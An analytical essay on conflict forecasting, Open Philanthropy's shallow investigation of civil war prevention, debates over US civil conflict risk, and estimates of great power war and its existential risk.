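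The mean of 0.132% may still be wrong, because it gives every distribution the same weight. Grilo calculates that even an annual risk of 0.0122% would require a 14.8% chance of extinction in any war that killed a tenth of humanity. He finds that chance implausibly high, while Clare finds it high but not absurd. Clare and Rani Martin had also reported that other distributions fit the war data about as well as a power law. The data therefore don't determine the absolute risk even to within a factor of a thousand, so Kempkey and colleagues had good reason to compare types of war instead.

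### Where violence happens, and when

Forecasting ordinary conflicts is a fairer test for researchers because they soon find out whether they were right. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a forecasting project. Entrants had to forecast how many people would die in armed conflict and say how uncertain each forecast was. According to PRIO (2024), 13 teams submitted 23 models. They made forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the period began, and retrospective forecasts for 2018 to 2023.

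One of the scores was the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from what happened (lower is better). For a forecast X and an outcome y, it is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X′ is a second, independent draw from the same forecast. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of 100 deaths next month and otherwise has none. Someone who always forecasts zero deaths gets an average score of 1. Someone who knows the true probabilities gets 0.99, only 1% better. When outbreaks are rare, then, even an excellent forecaster can hardly beat a model that never predicts one, and the competition used such a model as one of its benchmarks.

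In tests on past years, one team's neural network beat the benchmarks on average on two of the three scores, but a benchmark beat it on the third. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's forecasts as limited in accuracy and precision.

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) tested whether more detailed local data improve predictions of violence in Indonesia and Colombia, which have unusually good records. An earlier version of the study (Blattman, Dube and colleagues, 2019), which lists the same six authors in a different order, gives the full design. The team combined newspaper-based records of violence with over 400 other variables for Indonesian subdistricts and over 350 for Colombian municipalities. They trained four kinds of machine learning model on past years,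 combined the models, and predicted violence one year ahead, for 2008 to 2014 in Indonesia and 1998 to 2005 in Colombia.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranked a place that turned violent as riskier than one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. A "spike" here means an increase over the previous year of at least one standard deviation, which is 4.7 incidents in Indonesia and 3.4 in Colombia.

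| Outcome | All variables | Only whether the same outcome occurred last year | Only fixed traits | Only changing traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, five or more incidents | 0.935 | 0.808 | 0.920 | 0.874 |
| Indonesia, spike | 0.841 | 0.527 | 0.840 | 0.783 |
| Colombia, five or more incidents | 0.916 | 0.748 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| Colombia, spike | 0.798 | 0.521 | 0.768 | 0.750 |

The models were very good at identifying places with a lot of violence. They also predicted spikes fairly well, but in Indonesia a model that used only fixed traits, such as terrain and ethnic make-up, did as well as the full model. Fixed traits can't show which year will be worse, so the model must have been identifying places that are prone to spikes in general. The models did especially badly at predicting how far violence in a place would depart from its own historical average.

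A model with an AUC of 0.84 would still make a poor warning system, because only 3.3% of subdistricts have a spike in a given year. If it caught 80% of spikes and wrongly flagged 25% of the other subdistricts, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

The failure to predict timing may have several causes. The data may cover too few years to show how rare shocks affect violence. Outbreaks may depend on grievances that nobody measures, or on chance. Governments may also send troops where they expect trouble, and so prevent violence that would otherwise have occurred as the model predicted.

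News reports may somewhat improve predictions of when conflicts will break out. In countries with recent violence, that history is already a powerful predictor. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, which provides monthly forecasts for countries, calls predicting outbreaks without recent violence the "hard problem" and finds that the text of news reports adds significant predictive power in these cases. A warning would also be most useful there.

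### Whether the type of conflict predicts its severity

Experts sort conflicts into types, such as civil wars and insurgencies, partly in the hope that a conflict's type will help predict how bad it will become. Kushwaha and colleagues tested a version of this idea in Africa in *Data-driven conflict classification exposes weak predictive indicators*.

They first linked individual violent events into chains, joining events in neighbouring areas when violence in one area helped to predict violence in the next. At the scale they mostly used, areas about 66 km across and periods of 30 days, this produced 5,659 chains. They described each chain with 22 indicators of climate, geography, infrastructure, economics and population, and had an algorithm group similar chains together. The chains consistently fell into three types:

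- Major unrest, such as the Boko Haram insurgency, lasts for years in populous, well-connected regions and often crosses borders.
- Local conflict usually stays within one country and lasts for months.
- Sporadic and spillover events are brief and occur in remote or poor areas.

A chain's type gave almost no information about its severity. The researchers classed each chain's number of deaths, duration and geographical spread as low, medium or high. Knowing the type removed less than 0.1 of the about 1.3 bits of uncertainty about each measure. The researchers also trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict severity from the indicators. It did better than random guessing, but training it separately on each type generally made it less accurate or only slightly more accurate.

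Complexity Science Hub's *Data-Driven Analysis Reveals Three Archetypes of Armed Conflicts* (2026), a summary from the lead author's institute, says that knowing a conflict's type can make predictions worse. This may be partly because splitting the data by type leaves each model with fewer examples. It is clearer that these indicators contain little information about severity, however the conflicts are grouped. Types based on what the fighters want or who supports them might give better predictions, since none of the 22 indicators measures either.

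### Predicting a war and preventing one

Rugged terrain is one of the best predictors of violence in Colombia, but no programme can change it. A cause of violence can also be a poor predictor. Bazzi and colleagues note that causal studies link violence to changes in commodity prices and the weather, yet adding these variables to their year-ahead forecasts seldom helped. Stabilising prices might still prevent some violence, even though price changes seldom help predict where it will break out next.

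Researchers can therefore learn how to prevent violence without being able to predict it. Suppose 200 towns each have a 30% chance of serious violence in a given year, and a mediation programme halves that chance in 100 of them, chosen at random. On average, serious violence would occur in 15 of the towns with the programme and 30 of those without it. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, so one year might be enough to detect the effect, even though nobody could predict which towns would turn violent.

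Great power wars are too rare for the same experiment. Researchers would instead have to test a remedy on crises or dangerous military encounters, and argue separately that reducing these lowers the risk of war.

Research on what makes civil wars escalate looks more promising. Clauset and colleagues have data on 1,415 year-to-year changes from 188 civil wars, and they propose testing how escalation varies with geography, the fighters' aims and their allies' strength. For wars between states they have only 97 such changes, from 18 wars, so they suggest collecting data over periods shorter than a year. Within a few years, such research might begin to identify conditions worth changing.

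Researchers can already do well at identifying the places where violence is likely to persist, and a government could use this to decide where to send mediators or peacekeepers. A funder should be much more sceptical of proposals to estimate the absolute risk of a war larger than any on record, to establish from the number of wars whether the long peace will last, or to predict which small war will grow next year using the usual national and local indicators. Researchers have already tried all three with good data and several methods, so a new proposal would have to offer a different kind of evidence.

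## Civil wars: when doubts about tractability end an investigation

Knowing where violence is likely to persist is useful only if somebody can reduce it. In 2022, Open Philanthropy published a shallow investigation by Lauren Gilbert, a research fellow, into whether a private donor could help prevent or shorten civil wars. Gilbert was fairly convinced that the problem is important and gets too little money for its size, but she doubted that it was tractable, and Open Philanthropy did not investigate further. Because civil wars happen every year, Gilbert could examine actual attempts to stop them.

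The study took about two weeks. Gilbert read the major papers and spoke to about five experts, without fully checking their assumptions. Josh You, who announced the study in *New Shallow Investigations* (2022), explains that the default after a shallow investigation is to stop. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### How much harm civil wars do

Gilbert measured the harm to health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or injury. Dying at 40 instead of 80 counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with an injury that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two.

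Conflict and terrorism directly cost about 10.1 million DALYs a year, or 0.25% of the world total. That figure covers deaths and injuries from fighting. It leaves out people who die because a clinic has closed or because they have had to flee. Gilbert multiplied it by four to include them, which gives about 40 million, though she would have believed any multiplier from two to twenty. By her estimate, civil wars destroy about two thirds as many healthy years as malaria and neglected tropical diseases combined. (You's summary puts it at half.)

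Wars also make people poorer. Published estimates of the damage range from 1.25% to 12.3% of national income a year. Gilbert assumed that a war lowers annual growth by 5 percentage points for four years, so an economy that would have grown by 3% a year shrinks by 2% instead. She also assumed that the economy recovers fully by the tenth year. On these assumptions, an average war costs each resident about $1,000 and a typical low-income country $21 billion, and all the civil wars of 2017 together cost about $290 billion. The assumption of full recovery is optimistic, and when a reader raised the loss of long-term investment, Gilbert said she would probably revise it.

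To combine health and income, Open Philanthropy values one DALY at $100,000 and gives a dollar more weight when the recipient is poorer. A dollar for someone living on $1,000 a year counts as much as $50 for someone living on $50,000. By this standard, an average civil war does about $1.2 trillion of harm, four fifths of it through lost income.

In July 2022, the funder expected each dollar it gave to global health and wellbeing to do $1,100 to $1,200 worth of good. It could therefore have justified paying about $1 billion to prevent an average civil war, or $10 million to reduce the chance of one by a percentage point.

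The average may also be a poor guide because, as one reader of the study pointed out, the harm from civil wars is probably heavy-tailed. If so, a programme that prevents typical small wars would do far less good than the $1.2 trillion figure suggests, and one that prevents the rare enormous wars would do far more.

### Whether civil war is neglected

International spending on preventing and settling civil wars was $10 billion to $15 billion a year, excluding what governments spend on controlling their own territory. Gilbert calculated that this was $330 to $495 per DALY, or 1.5 to 2.5 times what the world spends per DALY on HIV/AIDS. By that measure, civil war is less neglected than HIV/AIDS.

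She then compared spending with economic losses. She multiplied the $290 billion lost in 2017 by 50 because the people who lose it are poor, which gives about $14.5 trillion. That is 966 times the $15 billion spent, compared with 497 times for HIV/AIDS, so civil war looks about twice as neglected by this measure.

The two ratios don't seem to measure the same losses. The 966 for civil war is exactly what lost income alone gives. The 497 for HIV/AIDS is what the funder's $100,000 per DALY gives if the world spends about $201 per DALY on the disease, so it appears to cover health alone. On health alone, the ratio for civil war is only 200 to 300. Including both health and income losses would raise civil war's ratio to about 1,230, but HIV/AIDS also reduces its victims' income, so its ratio would rise too. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that civil war is more neglected than HIV/AIDS.

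The first measure is also fragile, but because it depends on an uncertain total number of DALYs. Spending of $330 to $495 per DALY implies a total of about 30 million, but four times the direct figure is 40 million, which would lower the range to about $250 to $370. The world spends less per DALY on civil war than on HIV/AIDS if the true total is more than about seven times the direct figure, and seven is well inside the range that Gilbert found believable.

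Deciding what counts as spending on the problem matters even more:

| What counts as spending | Amount a year | Value of lost income per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| All aid to fragile states, 2018 | $76 billion | About 190 |
| Work to avert and settle civil wars | $15 billion | 966 |
| Private donations only | At most $300 million | At least 48,000 |

Most aid to fragile states is meant to relieve poverty, so the top row includes a lot of money that does little to prevent war. The bottom row leaves out governments, which do nearly all the work of preventing war. A donor might still prefer the bottom row, arguing that private money can go where governments won't act. But that is a claim about what private money can do, so it needs evidence of tractability.

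Gilbert's spending figures come mostly from 2013 to 2020, so they don't describe current budgets. Governments set those budgets, and one large contributor can change the total considerably. The number of active conflicts has also grown since she wrote.

### What might prevent a civil war

Gilbert reviewed ten approaches and roughly estimated the return on four of them, measured as the value of the good done per dollar.

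| Approach | Does it work, in Gilbert's view? | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| UN peacekeeping | Yes | Up to about 152 |
| Training in settling disputes | Promising | About 100 to more than 1,000 |
| Contact between hostile groups, and mass media | Promising | 833 for one contact programme |
| Mediation and diplomacy | Promising | 1,000 if it has a 0.52% chance of ending a war a year early |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Promising | None given |
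| Cash and job training | For incomes, but not for peace | None given |
| Investigative journalism | Sceptical | None given |
| Forecasting civil wars | Not really | None given |
| Disarmament and reintegration of fighters | No | None given |
| Community-driven development | No | None given |

The only approach she was willing to say works has a fairly low estimated return. The higher figures for dispute training and contact programmes depend on assumptions about how changes in people's behaviour would affect a whole war or a village's economy. The figure for mediation depends on an assumed chance of success.

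Disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration programmes collect fighters' weapons and help them return to civilian life. Nearly every peace settlement includes one, but researchers have rarely evaluated them, and a review that Gilbert consulted contained only two studies. The programme studied in Burundi increased employment, but the one in Sierra Leone did not. Neither weakened fighters' ties to their old groups or increased their support for the peace. Gilbert had expected better results. Two studies are too few to show that such programmes always fail. But governments and UN missions run most of them, so there was little for a private donor to fund even if they work.

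In community-driven development, a charity pays for local projects and lets residents choose them. The theory is that people who gain useful services will be less likely to support rebels. Rao and Mansuri reviewed many of these projects in 2013 and found no evidence that the projects bring communities together. In 2014, Crost, Felter and Johnson found that rebels sometimes attack the projects, which can make a conflict worse. For a funder, this is worse than no effect, because spending more would do more harm.

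Cash and job training are supposed to make fighting less attractive by giving young men something to lose. Most programmes raised incomes, and one in Liberia also seems to have kept men from joining the war in neighbouring Ivory Coast. But in Afghanistan, job training increased support for the government while cash increased support for the Taliban, and a programme in Uganda affected neither social cohesion nor protest.

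Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change habits of thought that lead to harmful behaviour. Former fighters often commit the small acts of violence that lead to larger ones, and small studies, including one trial of 999 men, have found that therapy makes them less violent. The effects fade with time, and therapy works better when combined with cash, which makes it more expensive. In a study of about 1,000 children, most of the improvement came from those who were least violent to begin with. That could be a serious weakness if a few very violent people do most of the damage.

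Gilbert also worried that poor countries have too few psychologists to expand the programmes. A co-author of the Liberian trial replied that it hadn't used trained counsellors, because the country has hardly any, and Gilbert accepted the point. The reply addressed one concern about reaching more people, but it left open whether treating more people would prevent a war.

Training communities to settle disputes has the same difficulty. In Liberia, Hartman, Blair and Blattman found that such training reduced violent disputes by 9% over three years, at about $14,000 per village. Gilbert extended this result to war by supposing that a national programme would make civil war 4.5% less likely. The return would then be close to 1,000 for a war as deadly as Liberia's, but nearer 100 for a less severe one. A programme in Nigeria reported a 43% reduction in violence, and she estimated its return at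 more than 1,000 even if the true effect was smaller. Gilbert would have spent research money on programmes like these first.

Contact between hostile groups reliably reduces the prejudice people admit to, though there is less evidence that it changes what they do. One programme in central Nigeria did change behaviour. As violence grew elsewhere, herders became less willing to go to market in the comparison villages but kept trading with farmers in the villages that took part. The programme prevented a decline of 13% to 19% in the share of herders selling there, for $60 a person. To get her return of 833, Gilbert assumed that continued trade would reduce a village's economic decline from 7% to 2%, a figure she called "essentially made up".

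Mass media is cheaper and reaches more people, but it can backfire. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a talk show intended to reduce prejudice increased it. One reader thought Gilbert should have said more about how all the approaches could backfire, since armed groups can seize resources that outsiders bring into a war, and people may see any aid as taking sides.

Whether any of these programmes would prevent civil wars depends on how the wars begin. Most of the experts Gilbert consulted thought that small violent incidents escalate more or less at random. If so, preventing a tenth of the incidents would prevent roughly a tenth of the wars. But organised groups fight wars, and their leaders may have reasons to fight that therapy and village training don't address. If most wars start for such reasons, reducing the number of ordinary disputes would prevent few of them. Gilbert named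 how wars start as her most important uncertainty, and more trials with individuals, even well-designed ones, wouldn't resolve it.

### The case for mediation

Mediators deal directly with the people who decide whether to continue a war, and they cost little. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, one of the larger mediation organisations, had an annual budget of about $42 million for work in 23 conflict zones, or roughly $2 million each. Gilbert calculated that its work would return 1,000 times its cost if a year of mediation had a 0.52% chance of ending a war one year sooner.

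The 0.52% is the chance at which mediation would be worth funding, and nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower. Academic findings conflict on whether mediation works, and Gilbert could not see how anyone would judge the quality of high-level talks.

Measuring an effect this small would be very hard. With 23 conflict zones and a 0.52% chance in each, mediators would end one war a year early about every eight years. Observers could not tell that from luck, because wars end for many other reasons. The return would be ten times higher if the chance were 5.2% and ten times lower if it were 0.052%, but a funder might not live long enough to tell 0.52% from 0.052%. So mediation could be an excellent use of money even though research on its overall success rate would be a poor one. A funder who wanted to support it would have to rely on judgement about particular mediators and talks.

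### Why peacekeeping offers a donor little

The end of a civil war is dangerous because neither side can trust the other to disarm. A side that disarms first may lose everything if the other cheats, so both have a reason to keep fighting. Peacekeepers can reduce the fear of cheating by watching both sides and warning each if the other starts to rearm.

The evidence that outside enforcement helps is fairly strong. According to figures that Gilbert took from the political scientist Barbara Walter, warring parties are more likely to reach a bargain when a third party is willing to enforce it (50% instead of 5%), and the settlement is more likely to hold (20% instead of 0.4%). Page Fortna, another political scientist, found that peacekeepers reduced the likelihood of renewed war by 75% up to the mid-2000s. Her estimate compares wars with and without peacekeepers, but governments don't choose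 at random where to send them. The estimate would be too high if governments preferred easy cases and too low if they preferred hard ones.

Peacekeepers can also react quickly once they are in a country. An expert told Gilbert about a town where, soon after a civil war, somebody murdered a girl and left her body outside a mosque. People beat up the local imam and threatened further attacks on Muslims the next day. The peacekeeping mission brought Muslim and Christian leaders together for a radio broadcast, and the violence stopped there. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, but it is an example of what a mission can do that a distant organisation can't.

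Gilbert lowered Fortna's estimate by 30%, which leaves a reduction of a little over half. Missions do best where there are few armed parties and a working state, and many recent civil wars have neither. Larger countries would also need far more peacekeepers. About 15,000 were enough for Liberia, with 5 million people, but the same ratio would require about 267,000 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 345,000 in Ethiopia.

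Even where peacekeeping works, a private donor can't buy much of it. The UN Security Council decides whether to send a mission, and Gilbert thought more money was unlikely to persuade it to send one it hadn't agreed to. Extra money does seem to help existing missions. Collier and Hoeffler found that doubling a mission's budget reduces conflict by 25%, which is a good result by 80,000 Hours' standards. But the UN was spending about $6.5 billion a year on peacekeeping, so a donor with $10 million could increase the total by only 0.15%. If returns are logarithmic, that would reduce conflict by about 0.06% in the countries that have missions.

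UN peacekeeping could certainly improve. The UN paid governments about $1,400 a month for each peacekeeper, roughly half of what South Africa spent on a soldier, so it relied on countries with cheaper armies. Peacekeeping training lasted two weeks. Better-trained troops keep the peace more effectively, but they cost more, and governments would have to agree to use them.

Gilbert's estimated return of up to 152 was about an eighth of what the funder required in July 2022. A return of 152 means averting a DALY for about $660, but the funder wanted to do so for $83 to $91. The funder later raised its requirement to slightly over 2,000, or about $50 per DALY.

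Lobbying could make up the difference if every dollar spent on it added more than seven dollars to peacekeeping budgets. That return is conceivable. The United States contributed $1.45 billion to UN peacekeeping missions in 2020, less than the UN had asked for. A $1 million campaign with a 1% chance of raising that sum by half would add $7.25 million on average, just enough to meet the 2022 requirement. To meet the later requirement, the campaign would need a chance of nearly 2%. Gilbert thought the idea was worth remembering, perhaps as part of a larger advocacy programme, but she had no estimate of such a campaign's chance of success, and it can't be inferred from good evidence that peacekeepers prevent wars.

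### What would reopen the investigation

After discussing the study, Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation team did not plan to continue to a medium-depth investigation. It said this could change if it substantially revised its estimate of the financial cost of civil war or the problem's tractability.

Peacekeeping would probably fall short of the July 2022 requirement even with a higher estimate of what a civil war costs. The economist Paul Collier puts the average cost at $64 billion, three times Gilbert's figure, and argues that damage to neighbouring countries doubles the total. Suppose both corrections are right and don't overlap, and that the harm to health is five times as large as Gilbert assumed, the top of her range. Preventing a war would then be worth nearly six times as much, and the return on peacekeeping would rise from 152 to about 890, which is still below the requirement.

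New evidence on tractability could make a much bigger difference. If researchers showed that training in dispute resolution prevents wars as well as fights, its return might exceed 1,000 without any change in the estimated cost. To show this, they would need to follow whole districts and record whether armed groups there recruit fewer people or carry out fewer attacks. These outcomes are closer to war than the attitudes a survey measures, and they occur much more often than war.

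The funder's decision seems reasonable on the evidence it had. It may have been wrong about mediation, since two weeks of reading could not settle that question. But the study had already shown that the link between individual behaviour and war was missing, and a more careful review of the same literature would not have supplied it.

### The wars left out of the study

Gilbert excluded civil wars in which great powers intervened, because reducing conflict in them would probably involve different processes. This removed Iraq, Afghanistan, Ukraine, Yemen, and Israel and Palestine. She thought her interventions were less likely to succeed in Syria or Ukraine than in Nigeria or Liberia.

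Those wars matter most for the argument about escalation in the 2026 paper on non-great-power conflict. A civil war can't directly set great powers against each other unless they become involved, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether that danger is tractable. It may be harder to reduce, since the Security Council is unlikely to send peacekeepers to a war in which its permanent members back opposite sides. Or it may be easier, because a donor concerned only with escalation doesn't have to end the war if the great powers' forces can be kept apart.

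The benefits would also differ. Gilbert's $1.2 trillion covers harm to people in the country at war. Suppose a civil war has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a great power war that kills 100 million people. That adds 50,000 expected deaths. At 40 DALYs each, those deaths add $200 billion to the harm from an average civil war, an increase of a sixth. If the chance were 1 in 50, the addition would be $8 trillion, several times the harm that Gilbert counted. Lost income and any risk of extinction would add to both figures. These rates are only illustrations, but the gap between them shows how little we can learn about escalation from a verdict based on local harm.

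Gilbert worried that her interventions would work in fewer and fewer civil wars, because foreign involvement in them had recently increased. Sudan, where outside states now back rival factions, was on her list of the countries most at risk. But civil wars don't begin with foreign armies, so a programme that calmed a dispute early enough might prevent great powers from ever becoming involved. Gilbert didn't count this benefit, though someone would still have to show that her interventions prevent wars at all.

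### Civil conflict in the United States

Some users of the Effective Altruism Forum have argued that the most neglected danger of civil conflict is in the United States. In January 2021, just after rioters broke into the US Capitol, one of them published a list of research questions about the country's possible collapse, ranging from civil war to a peaceful division into several states. The writer put the chance of collapse within 50 years at more than 0.5%, but doubted that the subject could compete with the most important causes.

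Another user made a much stronger claim in an entry for Open Philanthropy's 2022 competition for new causes, and published a longer version in July 2024, the day after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump. The writer estimated a 60% chance of "destabilisation", meaning authoritarian rule or civil conflict, within ten years, and considered 15% the lowest reasonable estimate.

The argument that destabilisation is a large-scale problem rests mainly on its indirect effects, which would make it an existential risk factor. A divided or authoritarian United States might lose control of nuclear weapons, become more likely to fight another great power, or stop cooperating on climate change and pandemics. Many of the people working on AI safety and biosecurity also live there, and most of the movement's money comes from there. These effects are plausible, but the writer didn't estimate how much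 any of them would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe. A commenter suggested Hungary as a realistic bad case, with biased institutions but continuing elections and no economic collapse. That outcome would have much smaller indirect effects than a civil war.

To assess neglect, the writer estimated that for every dollar Americans spend on reducing political polarisation, they spend $278, and at least $10, on activities that worsen it. This ratio measures opposition rather than neglect, and the longer version cites a report that put philanthropic spending on American democracy at $6 billion in the 2021–22 cycle. If the $278 estimate is roughly right, it mostly suggests that the problem is hard, because a donor's money would compete with far larger sums on the other side.

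The writer was "very confident the problem is quite difficult to solve" and had very low confidence in most of the proposed remedies, which include bodyguards for prominent politicians, support for local newspapers, and workshops for people of opposing views. In one study of such workshops, about 75% of participants felt less angry with the other side, but nobody knows how long this lasts. The writer's favourite remedy is a coalition of left and right that would change how elections work through ballot initiatives, in which citizens vote directly on a law. In California in 2020, getting a measure onto the ballot cost $2 million to $6 million, before any campaigning. The writer conceded that most remedies had unclear cost-effectiveness or appeared to fall short of the funder's usual standard, and asked for a medium-depth investigation.

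Several commenters said the essay's tone was itself an obstacle. It blamed the right for most of the danger, and one critic listed ways the left seemed just as authoritarian. Others disputed this, pointing out that few democracies have had a major candidate refuse to accept defeat in a national election. One commenter thought the bias made little difference because most of the remedies would work against extremism on either side.

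A more damaging reply was that Open Philanthropy's main donor is a well-known supporter of the Democratic Party, so conservatives would probably see any campaign he funded against polarisation as a campaign against them. A Republican reformer who accepted the money would lose influence among Republicans. If that's right, whether the programme is tractable could depend on who funds it.

One commenter, who had studied voting methods, supported electoral reform but thought that ranked-choice voting, the method with the most momentum, was among the least effective at discouraging polarising candidates. The commenter had found that some alternatives gave candidates more than twice as strong an incentive to appeal to their opponents' voters. A funder could use a finding like this because it compares reforms they could support.

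Much of the dispute about scale concerns a 4% annual risk of civil conflict. The figure comes from Barbara Walter's *How Civil Wars Start* and applies to partly democratic, partly autocratic countries where politics is organised along ethnic lines. Over ten years, a 4% annual risk compounds to about 34%. But the United States only just entered the partly democratic category on the scale Walter used, scoring 5 out of 10, and then returned to 6. A commenter objected that the average risk for a category is a poor guide to the risk for a country on its edge. The writer agreed that the figure was not an estimate for the United States, and relied more on an account of how polarisation could lead to violence.

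Andrew Blinkinsop, a doctoral candidate in political science at Berkeley, calls the risk of civil war in wealthy democracies negligible. In *America at a Crossroads*, his 2024 debate with the economic adviser Joseph Sullivan, he says political scientists generally require more than 1,000 battle deaths a year between organised groups to call a conflict a civil war. Protests and political unrest killed 25 Americans in 2020, the year of the country's largest street protests. A civil war needs many people willing to fight for a long time, and he thinks Americans are too comfortable and too isolated from one another to do that.

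Sullivan had opened the debate by arguing that officials fail to prevent crises they can't imagine. He answered Blinkinsop that an assassination might cause a large enough rise in murders to pass the threshold. Blinkinsop replied that murders count only if organised political violence causes them. Blinkinsop's argument is stronger, and Gilbert likewise found that civil wars occur almost exclusively in low-income countries. But few rich democracies have been as heavily armed and as divided as the United States, so a low rate of civil war among rich democracies doesn't prove that the risk there is zero. The low rate is also weak evidence about the risk of authoritarian rule, which can arrive without a war.

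In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the chance of an American civil war before 2031 at 4%. To count as a civil war, the fighting had to involve American forces and kill at least 500 people in six months. The writer's 60% also includes authoritarian rule, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but if the forecasters are right, most of that 60% would have to come from authoritarianism. A funder would want to know which of the two dangers a remedy addresses, since guarding politicians might prevent a spiral of revenge killings without making an elected government any less authoritarian.

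A commenter on the 2021 list argued that preventing a bad collapse might be as important as preventing another pandemic like COVID-19, but that humanity would very probably recover, so the risk ranked well below the leading existential risks. The list's author largely agreed and suggested concentrating on a much narrower problem, the security of American nuclear weapons during domestic unrest, which seemed fairly tractable and possibly neglected. The commenter agreed. Only a few people would have to act, and researchers could start by asking them what they would do if two officials both claimed to be president.

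## Great power war: a hard problem that is still recommended

Open Philanthropy set civil war aside because it doubted that a donor could do much about it. 80,000 Hours has similar doubts about war between great powers, but recommends working on it anyway. In its problem profile, *Great power conflict*, the researcher Stephen Clare also estimates the absolute risk. He counts the United States, China, Russia and India as great powers.

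### The chance of a war

Clare puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three. He counts a war only if it kills at least 1,000 people in battle within a year and has at least one of the four countries on each side. He thinks a third world war is much less likely.

He starts from the historical record. Over the past 500 years, great powers have fought about two major wars a century, which implies a 2% chance of one each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by 2100 would be about 80%. But there has been no such war since 1945, and if the risk had stayed at 2% a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would have been only 20%. Some researchers credit nuclear deterrence, democracy, trade and international institutions.

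To see how much the long peace should change the estimate, suppose someone in 1945 thought the annual risk of a major war was equally likely to stay at 2% or fall to 0.5%. Eighty years of peace would have a 20% chance if the risk stayed at 2% and a 67% chance if it fell, so the probability that it stayed at 2% drops from 50% to 23%. Averaging over the two possibilities with these updated probabilities gives a 43% chance of a major war by 2100, close to the 45% from Clare's own adjustment of the historical rate.

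However, the wars in the historical record were much larger than the war he is forecasting. His definition would include the Korean War and probably the 1962 border war between China and India. The long peace is therefore weaker evidence against the kind of war he is forecasting than against another world war.

Clare also cites Metaculus, whose users in June 2023 gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 19% for China and India before 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia before 2050. The chance of at least one war would be 46% if the three were independent, and about 20% if they could only happen together. The one-in-three estimate lies between these figures, but the forecasts are more than three years old.

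### From a war to an existential catastrophe

Clare's best guess is that war has a 0.05% to 2% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. He used different methods to estimate the low and high ends of that range.

The upper end comes from extrapolating the heavy-tailed sizes of past wars. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to wars since 1816, which implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% risk of extinction. Clare thinks this is too high because such a war would be over 100 times larger than the Second World War, and nearly all leaders would want to stop it. He uses 1% instead.

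For the lower end, Clare considers weapons one at a time. 80,000 Hours estimates a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, and he attributes about half of that, or 0.005%, to a major conflict. He then assumes that bioweapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war each add the same amount, for a total of 0.025%.

Finally, he doubles both ends, because a war could also ruin the long-term future without killing everyone. For example, a victorious dictatorship might entrench its power across the world. He guesses that this risk is about as large as the risk of extinction, but says it is really hard to know.

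The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 40, and the true value could lie outside that range. The lower end rests on the assumption that war adds no more risk through AI than through nuclear weapons, with no separate estimate for AI. The upper end depends on a power law, though other distributions fit the data about as well.

### What the range can decide

An absolute estimate lets a funder compare work on war with unrelated work, such as the health programme in an earlier example that saved 200 lives for $1 million. The funder can calculate how much $1 million would have to reduce the risk of war to do equally well.

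Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a risk of 0.025% to 1% amounts to 2 million to 80 million expected deaths. Smaller wars matter too. In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) estimated the chance of a war this century at least as deadly as the Second World War. Vasco Grilo reports that estimate as about 10%. The Second World War killed 66 million people, so a 10% chance adds at least 6.6 million expected deaths.

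| What the funder counts | Expected deaths this century | Share of the risk that $1 million must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0.025% | 2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction at 1% | 80 million | 1 in 400,000 |
| Extinction at 0.025%, plus a war like the Second World War | 8.6 million | 1 in 43,000 |
| Extinction at 1%, plus a war like the Second World War | 86.6 million | 1 in 433,000 |

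If $1 million removes more than 1 part in 43,000 of the risk, work on war is better than the health programme even at the lower estimate of extinction risk. If it removes less than 1 part in 433,000, the health programme is better even at the higher estimate. The choice depends on the chance of extinction only between these values.

Including the smaller war narrows the uncertainty from a factor of 40 to a factor of 10. A funder who cares mainly about future generations can't narrow it this way, because only the existential risk matters much to them. The table doesn't show either funder how much of the risk $1 million would remove. The estimate of absolute risk sets a standard for tractability, but someone still has to find a project that meets it.

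### Effects on other risks

Clare's estimate of 0.05% to 2% leaves out the indirect harm from international tension, which he considers an existential risk factor. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the number of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the treaty that banned them. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan. Clare worries that rivals racing to develop AI will neglect safety, or that one will attack because it fears falling behind.

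Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* describes five routes from tension to catastrophe: a failure to cooperate against some other danger, a disaster involving new technology, nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule, and a second disaster that strikes a world weakened by war. Clare modeled each route by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

The technology route has three steps: somebody develops a new weapon of extreme power, somebody uses it, and this causes an existential catastrophe. Suppose the first step has a 60% chance. Without a great power war, the second has a 15% chance and the third 1%, so the risk is 0.09%. With a war, the second rises to 50% and the third to 2%, so the risk is 0.6%. (These values all fall within Clare's ranges.) If the chance of war is one in three, the total risk is 0.26%. Preventing war for certain would lower it to 0.09%, so war adds 0.17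 percentage points, or about two thirds of the total.

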